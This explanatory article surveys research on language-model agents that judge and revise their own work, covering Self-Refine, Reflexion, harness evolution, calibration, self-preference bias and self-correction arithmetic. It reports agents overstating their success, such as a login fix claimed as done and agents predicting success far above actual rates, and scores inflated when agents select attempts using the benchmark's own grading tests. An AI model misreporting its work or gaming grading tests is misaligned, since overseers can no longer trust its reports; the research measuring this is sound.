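# How language-model agents assess and improve themselves

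## The parts of a self-improvement loop

Self-improving agents are AI systems that judge their own attempts at a task and use those judgments to improve, without a person correcting each attempt. Some revise an answer they have just given. Others write notes about what went wrong, rework their own instructions, train on records of past work or edit the program code they run on. Most of this research dates from 2022 or later and builds on large language models, though the idea is decades older. Every method needs some signal that one attempt was better than another, and much of the disagreement over how well these systems work is about where that signal comes from.

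### One agent and one failed task

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights and its context. Training sets the weights, which are billions of numbers that stay fixed when someone uses the model. The context is all the text the model receives when it answers: the prompt (the instruction), any notes, and the history so far. An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it takes an action, sees the result and continues. The harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the code around the model that carries out its actions and supplies its tools and memory.

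In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a coding agent has to fix a login page that lets people in when the password field is empty. Suppose the agent opens the login file, adds a line that rejects an empty password, and reports that the bug is gone. Two automatic tests then run. One submits an empty password, and the page refuses it. The other submits a null value, meaning no password at all, and gets in.

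The trajectory of that attempt is its full record, from the first file opened to the final message. A rollout is one run of the agent on one task, including scoring. The trajectory includes the agent's report that the bug is gone, but the score depends on what the login page now does, not on that report. A second rollout might go differently even if nothing changed, because models vary from run to run. But suppose the failed test's error message goes into the context for the second rollout. The agent reads that a null password got through, adds a second check, and passes both tests.

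### Attempt, assess, store, attempt again

Every method here shares four steps. The agent attempts a task. An evaluator, which may be a test, a rule, a reference answer or a model, assesses the attempt. Something from the assessment is stored, and the agent then attempts the same task again or a different one. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) writes the update as a function, where the new agent is *f*(old agent, trajectory, feedback).

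The third step makes this a loop of improvement. Without it, the second attempt relies on chance, though it often succeeds. Many methods also assess twice, first to find out what went wrong and then to decide whether to keep a proposed change.

The methods differ in what they store.

| What changes | In the login example | How long it lasts | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | The corrected login code | This task only | Anyone who can judge the answer |
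| A note | "The first fix missed null passwords" | Usually the next few attempts at the same task | Anyone |
| The prompt | A standing instruction to check for missing values | Every task that uses the prompt | Anyone |
| A memory | An entry on password checks in a list of lessons | From task to task, until an edit removes it | Anyone with the patience, once the list is long |
| The weights | Training that makes such checks more likely | Until further training | Nobody directly; people must test the behaviour |
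| The harness | A rule that all tests must run before the agent may stop | Every run with that harness | Anyone who reads code |

Researchers differ on which changes count as "self-improvement". *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does not count a better answer as lasting improvement of the agent, even if someone saves the answer, unless the revision also changes something reusable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also separates the agent's lasting configuration, which is its weights and scaffold, from the working state it discards when a task ends. It describes scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse, and weight changes as slower and more expensive but more stable. A note about a failure is hard to classify because the agent keeps it after the attempt but often discards it when the task ends.

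### Where the feedback comes from

The same stored lesson can rest on very different evidence.

Some methods use no feedback. In one, called self-consistency, the agent answers a question several times and returns the most common answer. This works for a sum, where it is easy to tell whether two answers match, but much less well for a software patch.

The next source is the model's own judgement. The model rereads its work and decides whether it is right. This judgement is always available, but it can be wrong without anyone noticing. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested a model with 1.5 billion weights using Reflexion, a method in which a model retries a task with written reflections on its past failures. The model had to decide for itself whether it had failed, and it judged itself correct on every question in two mathematics tests, so it never retried. Larger models judge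 better, but their explanations of failure still need checking. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, hid the official verdicts from their agents and inspected the lessons the agents drew from failed attempts. In 25% to 53% of the lessons reviewed, depending on the model, method and test, the agent blamed the failure on the wrong cause.

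Execution results come from outside the model. For example, a test fails, a compiler prints an error, or a web page does or doesn't change. These results show what happened, but they cover only what somebody thought to check. The first login fix would have passed if the empty-password test had been the only one. Tests that the agent writes itself are even weaker evidence, because the agent can build the same misunderstanding of the task into both the code and the test.

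Ground-truth labels, the known correct answers, are the strongest source of feedback, but an agent in ordinary use seldom has them. Research tasks come with them, so they can easily leak into the method. If a loop stops revising as soon as the answer matches the label, it can only change wrong answers, so its score cannot fall.

The last two sources overlap when the tests that an agent runs are also the tests that grade it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this access raises scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks done at a computer's command line, three models averaged about 68% with a single try. When they had five tries and chose the best themselves, they reached 72.3%. Using the benchmark's own tests to choose instead raised the figure to 82.0%.

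### The goal, written down

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, a method that rewrites prompts by diagnosing failed runs, state a goal general enough to cover both prompt-writing and training. In slightly simplified notation:

> maximise over *P* and *W*:  E[ *μ*( *Φ*(*x*; *P*, *W*), *m* ) ],  with (*x*, *m*) drawn from *T*, using at most *B* rollouts

*Φ* is the agent, which takes a task *x* and returns a result. *P* stands for its prompts and *W* for its weights. The scoring rule *μ* compares the result with the grading material *m* and gives a number from 0 to 1. The grading material might be a correct answer or a set of unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of behaviour). E means the average over *T*, the distribution of tasks the agent might face. GEPA tries to raise this average by changing only *P*, while harness methods change the code inside *Φ*.

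The loop has a budget *B* because rollouts cost money. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 rollouts across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, a little under two dollars each. A loop that tries 50 versions of a prompt on 100 tasks would need 5,000 rollouts.

Methods that change *W* mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in that paper). It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely, while limiting how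 far the model can move at once. PPO, the older standard method, needs a second model of similar size to estimate how good an answer should be. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second model. Agrawal and colleagues compared their prompt-writer with GRPO runs that took 24,000 rollouts.

### Held-out tasks

The formula is an average over all tasks in *T*, but a loop scores the agent on only a sample of them. That score can rise without the agent getting better at the rest.

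An agent can improve by storing fixes for the particular tasks it has practised on. Zhao and colleagues found that agents learning only from their failures could often solve some of the tasks they had previously failed, but rarely improved on tasks they had never seen.

A score can also rise by luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) analyses a step that nearly all these systems share, in which they propose a change, score it on a small set of tasks, and keep it if the score went up. If a change makes the agent worse by exactly one standard error, the typical size of the measurement's random error, it will still look like an improvement about one time in six, and the loop will keep it. In those cases the measurement is too high by about 1.53 standard errors on average, so the logs show an average gain of about half a standard error from a change that did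 harm. Choosing the best of several candidates adds to the bias, because the winner tends to have the luckiest score.

The effect is large at the task-set sizes people use. In a preregistered study, Hu and Tang let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. With 16 tasks for choosing between versions, the final score on those tasks was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on separate tasks. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) re-scored everything produced by 16 runs of two methods, one of them GEPA, using eight rollouts per task instead of the loops' one. It found that the gains inside the loops reflected noise.

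The remedy is for the researcher to hold some tasks out of the process entirely, then score both the starting agent and the final one on them. Hu and Tang found that 64 held-out tasks are enough to remove the bias on average. Any single estimate is still off by about 6 points, though, and many published gains are not much bigger than that.

### Equal computation

Even a gain on held-out tasks can be wrongly credited to self-criticism when it comes from extra model calls. Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, makes seven calls if it runs for three rounds. Comparing it with a single call is unfair, because a majority vote over seven independent answers would probably beat a single call too. This problem has been known since at least 2024, when *Reasoning in Token Economies* found that self-consistency, which uses such a vote, was very competitive once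 budgets were taken into account. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) reported that Reflexion with GPT-4 scored 87.8% on a set of programming problems for $3.90, while a plain retry baseline scored 92.0% for $2.51.

Mirzaei compared each method with repeated sampling, set the sampling budget to match that method's measured usage, and calculated confidence intervals. The methods were reliably better than repeated sampling in none of the 36 comparisons and reliably worse in ten. The tests used mathematics questions and models with at most 7 billion weights, so the result may not hold for large agents. Wang and colleagues tested large agents, giving each method five rounds or samples. Evolving the harness with access to the benchmark's tests led to an average of 69.7% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 82.0% for five plain attempts with the same tests. Two runs of 89 tasks are too few to settle a difference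 of a point or two, but the gap here is about 12 points.

Repeated sampling doesn't always work best. On the long interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, Wang and colleagues found that revising the harness for the game at hand beat a search baseline with the same budget by 80%. They attribute this to the room left for improvement, the unfamiliar rules and the detailed feedback that games supply. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that independent tries worked better for competitive programming, but it limits this conclusion to self-contained problems and excludes interactive work such as software engineering.

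### The tests that recur

Five benchmarks come up again and again in this research.

- HumanEval: 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021).
- GSM8K: grade-school word problems in mathematics, each with a single whole number as its answer.
- HotpotQA: questions that need facts from more than one document.
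- ALFWorld: household chores in a simulated home, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere else.
- AppWorld: errands across simulated everyday apps, which the agent operates by writing code.

### From self-referential systems to language models

Ren and colleagues, including the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, trace the early history of self-improving systems. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its rules of thumb as code that it could rewrite and test. Schmidhuber objected in 1987 that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules. That year he proposed a self-referential system in which an evolutionary process would improve the learning procedure as well as the solutions it found. In 1993 he described a neural network that learns to change its own weights.

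Schmidhuber also worked on how such a system could tell a good change from a bad one. The success-story algorithm of the 1990s undid self-modifications that had not increased the long-term rate of reward. The Gödel Machine of 2003 was stricter. It may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. Researchers tried to build versions of it, but practical systems of that era had to search through low-level code or raw weights, where useful changes are rare.

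Language models made the search much easier because a proposed change could now be a sentence. In 2022, STaR trained a model on its own written reasoning when that reasoning led to correct answers, and ReAct interleaved reasoning with actions in the pattern that most agents still follow. Self-Refine, Reflexion and Promptbreeder, which evolves prompts by mutation and selection, followed in 2023. All five work without proving that a change is an improvement. STaR compares final answers with known ones, Self-Refine relies on the model's own judgment, and Promptbreeder scores each new prompt on a batch of training questions.

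## How a model judges its own work

An agent with no tests to run and no answer key can still ask a language model whether an attempt succeeded. It can do this in at least five ways, which miss different kinds of mistakes.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The task, sometimes the finished work, and a request for a number | A figure such as 80% | Mistakes the model doesn't recognise when it rereads them |
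| P(True) | A question, one proposed answer, and the options "True" and "False" | The probability the model gives to "True" | The same mistakes |
| Self-consistency | One question, asked several times | The most common answer and its share of the vote | Mistakes that most of the samples share |
| Rubric | The task, the work and a list of criteria | A yes or no for each criterion | Anything the list leaves out |
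| Self-written tests | The task and the code, from which the model writes inputs and expected results | Pass or fail, from running the code | Cases the model didn't think of, and wrong expected results |

When a model states its confidence, the number is just more generated text. P(True) uses the model's internal probabilities instead. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They recorded the probability the model gave to "true". For their largest model, with 52 billion weights, answers that received more than 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. With no examples in the prompt, however, most of the probabilities were near 50% whether or not the answer was right. Including twenty examples made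 them far more informative. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and mathematics than for short answers.

Self-consistency samples several answers and treats agreement among them as a sign of correctness, without asking the model to evaluate them. This works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. With five independent samples on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 68% of the time if each sample has a 60% chance of being right. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than using a single sample. Voting works better on open questions, because wrong answers tend to scatter and the right one can win with well under half the votes. However, a natural misreading of the question can lead most samples to the same wrong answer.

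A rubric splits one vague question into many narrow ones, which makes the source of a bad verdict easier to find, but the judge can still get the narrow questions wrong. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas". Their twelve judges agreed with the program on 81% to 91% of these criteria.

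Tests that an agent writes for its own code rely partly on the model's judgment, because the computer runs the code but the model decides what the result should be. If the model gets that wrong, the agent may "fix" code that was already correct.

### Calibration

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. Of all the attempts it rates at 80%, about 80% should be right. To measure this, Kadavath and colleagues sorted predictions by confidence, split them into ten bins of equal size, and averaged the mismatch:

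> calibration error = (1/10) × Σ | conf(*b*) − acc(*b*) |,  summed over bins *b* = 1 to 10

Here conf(*b*) is the average confidence in a bin and acc(*b*) is the share of items in that bin that were right. A perfectly calibrated judge scores zero.

A calibrated judge can still be useless for choosing between attempts. If 22% of attempts succeed, a judge that gives every attempt a 22% chance of success has no calibration error, but its estimates don't separate good attempts from bad ones. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and how well the judge separates good attempts from bad. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and answering "50%" every time gives 0.25.

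It matters when an agent is asked how likely it is to succeed. *Blind Spots* (2026) describes asking before the agent starts work at the command line, using only the task instruction and averaging five estimates. An estimate made that early can reflect how hard the task looks, but not how the attempt went. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) instead has the agent estimate at every step the chance that the whole run will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. The agent predicts the final outcome rather than whether each step is correct because a long task can usually be completed in many ways, so there may be no single correct next step.

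A model has the most information when it is asked to judge its work after finishing, but its answers can still be badly wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents built on Google's Gemini predicted success on 77% of tasks and succeeded on 22%. Telling the agents to look for bugs, rather than to review the work, tended to give the best calibration, though they remained overconfident. Part of the overconfidence therefore seems to come from how the question is phrased.

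### The same judge on easy and hard tasks

Many loops use a judge as a filter, keeping the attempts it accepts and throwing away the rest. The quality of what remains depends on the judge, but also on how often the agent was right to begin with. Suppose a share *a* of attempts is right, and the judge accepts right attempts at rate *s* and wrong ones at rate *e*. Then:

> share right among those accepted = *as* / (*as* + (1 − *a*)*e*)

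Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right attempts and 30% of wrong ones. If an agent makes 100 attempts and half are right, the judge accepts 45 right ones and 15 wrong ones, so 75% of what it keeps is right. On harder tasks, where only 10 of the 100 are right, it accepts 9 right ones and 27 wrong ones, so only 25% of what it keeps is right. The share falls because more of the attempts are wrong, even though the judge is no worse than before.

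The judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that an attempt is right by *s*/*e*, which is 3 here. On the hard tasks, this raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:3, or 25%. To get back to 75%, the judge would have to accept only about 3% of wrong attempts instead of 30%. Testing the judge on easy tasks would not reveal this problem.

A second opinion would triple the odds again if its mistakes were independent of those in the first. That is unlikely when the same model gives both opinions, because it will probably miss a bug that it missed the first time.

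### When checking is easier than producing

People often justify self-judging by saying that it is easier to check an answer than to come up with one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a quantity they could measure, the generation-verification gap:

> gap = average score of the answers after filtering − average score of all the answers

In the example above, for a single question, the gap is 25 points when half the attempts are right and 15 points when a tenth are. Filtering raises the average quality of the model's output in both cases, but in the second it still lets through three wrong answers for every right one. If the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero.

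Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible. It is 50% in the first case and about 17% in the second. This makes comparisons between models fairer, because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point.

In one study, researchers sampled 128 answers to each question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and had models score them. On mathematics problems, nearly all the checking methods failed to improve the smallest models' results, even though these models got some of the problems right. With the more reliable methods, the relative gap, which is the gain from checking as a share of the room for improvement, grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model.

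The gap also depended on the kind of task. On trivia questions it was below one point for every model, including one that answered 41% of them correctly. This makes sense, because a model of any size that never learned a fact has little to check an answer against. The gap should be larger for sudoku, since anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated numbers. On four-by-four puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 72 billion weights from about 9% to 26%, but smaller Qwen models gained nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had seen plenty of examples of checking mathematics in training, but not of checking sudoku. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size at which sudoku checking starts to work may be different for current models.

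With the judge held fixed, the gap also shrank as the model producing the answers got stronger, because its remaining mistakes were harder to spot. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them. Combining checking methods widened the gap slightly. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three methods gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points separately and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

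The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the models' own filtered answers. The answers also became less varied, possibly because the judge had been rejecting ones that were correct but unusual.

### Whether models favour their own answers

A model judging answers can also show self-preference, the tendency to rate its own output above equally good work by others. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that three models could pick out their own text more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to get better or worse at this, self-preference rose and fell with it, which suggested that models favour their own writing because they recognise it.

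Newer models also show this pattern. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. Claude Opus 5 had a bias of 0.97 places. It ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but this mostly reflected the quality of its answers, since the other models also put them first.

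A simple explanation for this bias is that a model writes and judges with the same habits. If its training led it to prefer one treatment, or one way of laying out an answer, it will produce that and then reward it. Name recognition cannot explain the bias, which got slightly smaller when the researchers labelled each answer with its author. Removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference.

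The comparison has no outside standard of correctness, because the physicians' review of the answers was incomplete. Some of the bias could also be noise. A judge that ranks answers almost at random will put its own weak answers nearer the middle than good judges do, which looks like favouritism. This might explain the bias of the two Qwen models, whose answers came last, but it can't explain that of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers were already near the middle.

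Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that earlier researchers mistook confusion for bias. A judge that gets a mathematics problem wrong and then prefers its own wrong answer to a right one may be favouring itself, or it may not know how to solve the problem. To tell these apart, they replaced the judge's answer with a wrong answer from another model and measured how often the judge preferred that one to the right answer. They counted as self-preference only the difference between this rate and the rate at which the judge preferred its own wrong answer.

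They reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons. Uncertainty on hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. The effect disappeared in the news-summary tests from the 2024 work on self-recognition, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' inferior summaries. But some bias remained elsewhere, especially in larger models. On a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points. Most of these models are at least a generation older than the ones Ansari and colleagues tested.

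Rubrics reduce self-preference compared with asking a judge to choose between two answers, but they don't remove it. Pombal and colleagues counted how often a judge passed a criterion that the work had failed, and compared the rate for the judge's own work with the rate for work by unrelated models. On programming problems, where the judge had to say whether code would pass a given test, both Claude 4.5 models made this mistake about 1.7 to 1.8 times as often with their own code. GPT-5 made it 20 times as often, although it was also the most accurate judge, at 97%. A strong model's failures tend to be on hard problems, which may inflate these ratios, but Pombal and colleagues say the bias remains after they control for difficulty. On instruction-following tasks, the effect was statistically clear for only two of the twelve judges.

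When an agent judges itself, confusion and favouritism both let its mistakes through, but they need different fixes. Using another model as judge removes the favouritism, but it doesn't solve the trouble with hard questions unless the new judge is also better at the task. Pombal and colleagues got lower bias and equal or better accuracy from a majority vote of five judges from different model families, and found that the quality of the judges mattered more than their variety.

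### Which step mattered

A single verdict on a run of 50 actions doesn't show which ones the agent should change. Some training methods therefore have a model score every step, a task known as credit assignment.

Early results on a related problem, finding the first mistake in a written chain of reasoning, were poor. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) reported that the best model they tested, GPT-4, was right 53% of the time, on puzzles simple enough that people without special training almost always agreed on the answer. Models have improved a great deal since, but finding a mistake is not the same as finding the step that decided the outcome. An agent may open the wrong cupboard without affecting the result, or make a sensible move when it can no longer complete the task.

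Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, measured what steps contributed by replaying them. The runs came from ALFWorld, the simulated household, where a program can return to any moment and try something else. An agent built on a small Qwen model made 50 runs. At each step, Zhang repeated the action the agent had taken at least three times, letting the agent carry on to the end each time. Zhang then drew four other actions that the same agent might have taken and played each of those to the end at least three times as well. The step's contribution is the difference:

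> contribution = success rate after the actual action − success rate after the alternatives

The comparison took 20,538 replays. It excluded the 13% of steps where the agent didn't offer four different valid alternatives. Of the remaining 1,768 steps, 30.5% had a measurable effect on the outcome.

Zhang then compared these contributions with scores from a larger Qwen model acting as judge. Within a typical run, the rank correlation between the two was 0.114, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The 95% interval ran from 0.027 to 0.168, so there was probably some agreement. But it overlapped with the interval for the same scores after shuffling, and under a rule Zhang had fixed in advance, that meant the judge counted as no better than a placebo. In a cruder comparison, the judge and the replays agreed 60% of the time on whether a step belonged in the upper or lower half of its run,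 a little above chance. Neither the judge nor the agent's own confidence was better than random selection at identifying the steps that had changed the outcome.

For 1,184 steps, however, every replay failed whichever action the agent took, and about three tries per action can rule out only a difference of more than 63 percentage points. The judge may therefore have been right about some effects that the replays were too few to detect. The audit also covers only one judge and one simulated environment, so it does not show whether a stronger judge would do better.

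*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, also from ALFWorld. It uses a model to estimate the probability that each step made progress. In groups of runs that had all failed, reaching or picking up the right object scored above 0.8, while actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" scored below 0.15. In 70 of 72 runs, the top-scoring step was an action that had some effect. These scores are sensible, and they give an agent something to learn from when every run has the same result. But they show that the model can recognise an action that looks useful, which is easier than determining whether the run would have ended differently without it.

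An agent that scores its own work accurately may still not improve. Across seven games, *S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation between how accurately models scored their own moves and how much they improved afterwards.

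## Revising an answer without outside feedback

A judgement improves an answer only if the model can act on it. The most direct way to try is intrinsic self-correction, in which a model rereads its answer and revises it without seeing any test results, search results or the correct answer.

### Draft, critique, revise, stop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built the whole loop from one model and three prompts.

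1. The model writes a draft.
2. The same model reads the task and the draft and writes feedback. Examples in the prompt show it how to point to a particular line or phrase and suggest a change.
3. The model rewrites the draft, with all its earlier versions and feedback in the context.
4. The loop stops after a set number of rounds (at most four in these experiments), or when the feedback includes a signal that the work is good enough.

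One draft program added the numbers from 1 to *N* one at a time. The feedback called this slow and suggested the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2, which the revised program used.

With GPT-4, the results varied enormously by task:

| Task | What the score counts | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | Share preferred, head to head | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | Share preferred, head to head | 3.8% | 36.2% |
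| Inventing acronyms | Share preferred, head to head | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Writing with 20 to 30 required concepts | Concepts covered | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making code readable | Variables with suitable names | 27.4% | 56.2% |
| Making code faster | Programs sped up | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics | Problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The head-to-head figures make the improvement look larger than it is, because a reply that is only slightly better can win most comparisons. The content of the feedback still mattered. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none. Extra attempts don't explain all of the gain, since people preferred the refined output even when it had to beat four separate first drafts.

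In mathematics, revision produced almost no gain with any model. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed revisions of mathematics and code. The model had misidentified where the error was in 33% of them, suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%, and carried out good feedback badly in the other 6%.

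### Gains that depended on the answer key

Other researchers had reported much larger gains on reasoning tasks. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced those gains to ground-truth labels. The earlier methods had used the labels to decide when to stop revising, so they never changed a right answer. Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of loop with and without the labels, for up to two rounds, on GSM8K, HotpotQA and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

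| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with labels | Revised twice, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 100 or 200 questions, so some of the smaller drops could be chance, but all six comparisons showed a drop. On multiple-choice questions, the labels also helped because learning that an answer is wrong rules out one of the options.

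The wording of the prompts caused some of the drop in scores. One prompt told the model to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. With GPT-4 Turbo, a more neutral request to verify the answer lowered the score by only half a point on each of the two tests. But none of the three wordings improved the scores of GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 2. Llama 2 fell from 62% to between 30% and 42% on GSM8K after two rounds.

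Huang and colleagues also questioned the fairness of the comparisons. In the task with 20 to 30 required concepts, Self-Refine's first prompt did not make clear that the model had to use all of them, but its feedback prompt had the model identify any that were missing. When they put that requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts in a single call, and applying Self-Refine afterward lowered coverage to 75.1%. Extra computation was another confound. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debating their answers scored 83.0% on GSM8K using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers (self-consistency) scored 88.2%. That experiment tested debate, not one model revising alone, but Mirzaei's later tests at equal budgets had similar results.

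A revision prompt can help by adding an instruction, even if the model can't judge its own answers. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) had a small Mistral model revise its answers to questions about social stereotypes, using prompts that told it to avoid bias. Its share of unbiased answers to questions about age rose from 58.6% to 87.0%. The correct answer was always that the text didn't contain the information, so prompting the model to be more cautious could fix wrong answers with little risk of changing correct ones. In a separate test on toxic language, the model's revisions reduced toxicity more often than the model correctly picked the less toxic of two of its own responses.

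### The arithmetic of a second look

Suppose a model's first answers are right with probability *a*. On the second look it spoils a share *h* of its right answers and fixes a share *f* of its wrong ones. Then:

> new accuracy = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Take a model that is right 80% of the time, spoils 5% of its right answers and fixes 15% of its wrong ones. It keeps 76 right answers out of 100 and gains 3, which leaves it at 79%. Although it fixes errors at three times the rate it creates them, it gets slightly worse, because it has four times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to fix. Revision pays only when

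> *f* > *h* × *a*/(1 − *a*)

At 50% accuracy, *f* only has to exceed *h*. At 80% it has to exceed 4*h*, and at 95% it has to exceed 19*h*.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived an equivalent formula in *Confidence v.s. Critique* and measured both rates for eleven models. On GSM8K, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones and fixed 44.9% of its wrong answers, so its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo spoiled only 3.2% of its right answers and fixed 23.9% of its wrong ones, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. It had so few wrong answers to begin with that it would have had to fix about 47% of them to keep its accuracy from falling.

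A more critical prompt doesn't solve this, because it tends to make a model spoil more right answers as well as fix more wrong ones. On average over three tests, Llama 3 spoiled 9% of its right answers and fixed 29% of its wrong ones when simply asked the question again. With a prompt that encouraged it to look for errors, it spoiled 32% and fixed 49%. With one that encouraged confidence, it spoiled 4% and fixed 15%.

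A model that changes its answers isn't necessarily correcting itself. If it made a second, independent attempt at each question, it would fix some wrong answers and spoil some right ones, but its accuracy would stay the same on average. A fall in overall accuracy after revision therefore means that revising worked worse than starting again.

The same formula applies to repeated revision. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes that the two rates stay constant from round to round, in which case accuracy approaches *f*/(*f* + *h*) regardless of where it started. In the example above, that limit is 75%, so repeated revision would raise the accuracy of a model that starts at 60% and lower that of one that starts at 80%.

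On *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science problems, revision made 342 answers worse and improved 233 across five models that don't reason at length before answering. The loss was 2.6% on easy questions, where most first answers were right, and 1.1% on hard ones. In 69.6% of the answers that got worse, the model had identified a problem that didn't exist.

### Missing real errors and giving up right answers

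Tyen and colleagues found that GPT-4 could locate the first mistake in a chain of reasoning only about half the time. They also tested what happens when a model is told where the mistake is. They took written solutions by Google's PaLM 2, kept everything before the first faulty step, and had the model rewrite that step until it differed from the original, then continue to a new answer. On puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, this fixed 44% of the wrong answers and made 7% of the right ones wrong. Restarting from a random step fixed only 20% of the wrong answers.

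So the model could often do the task once it knew where to restart, although a retry at any step would have produced nearly half of the gain on these puzzles. Knowing the location of an error also tells the model that there is one, which is the most valuable information an answer key provides. Even with this help, revision can lower accuracy. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, at these two rates, revision would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but would lower it from 99% to 92.8%.

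A model may also overlook an error because the error is in its own text. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical mistakes, some as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. On average, 14 models without reasoning training reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the mistake appeared to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced this gap by 89.3%, so these models could correct the planted errors but usually didn't do so unprompted. Mistakes that models had really made were harder for them to catch. When Tsui presented these mistakes as a user's, models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

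Models can also fail in the opposite way, by giving up correct answers when someone questions them. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, in which ten models answered questions in seven classification tasks and were then challenged on each answer, whether it was right or wrong. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average. Even challenges that contained no evidence about the question lowered accuracy, by about 8 points for "Are you sure?" and about 23 for "I don't think so, are you sure?"

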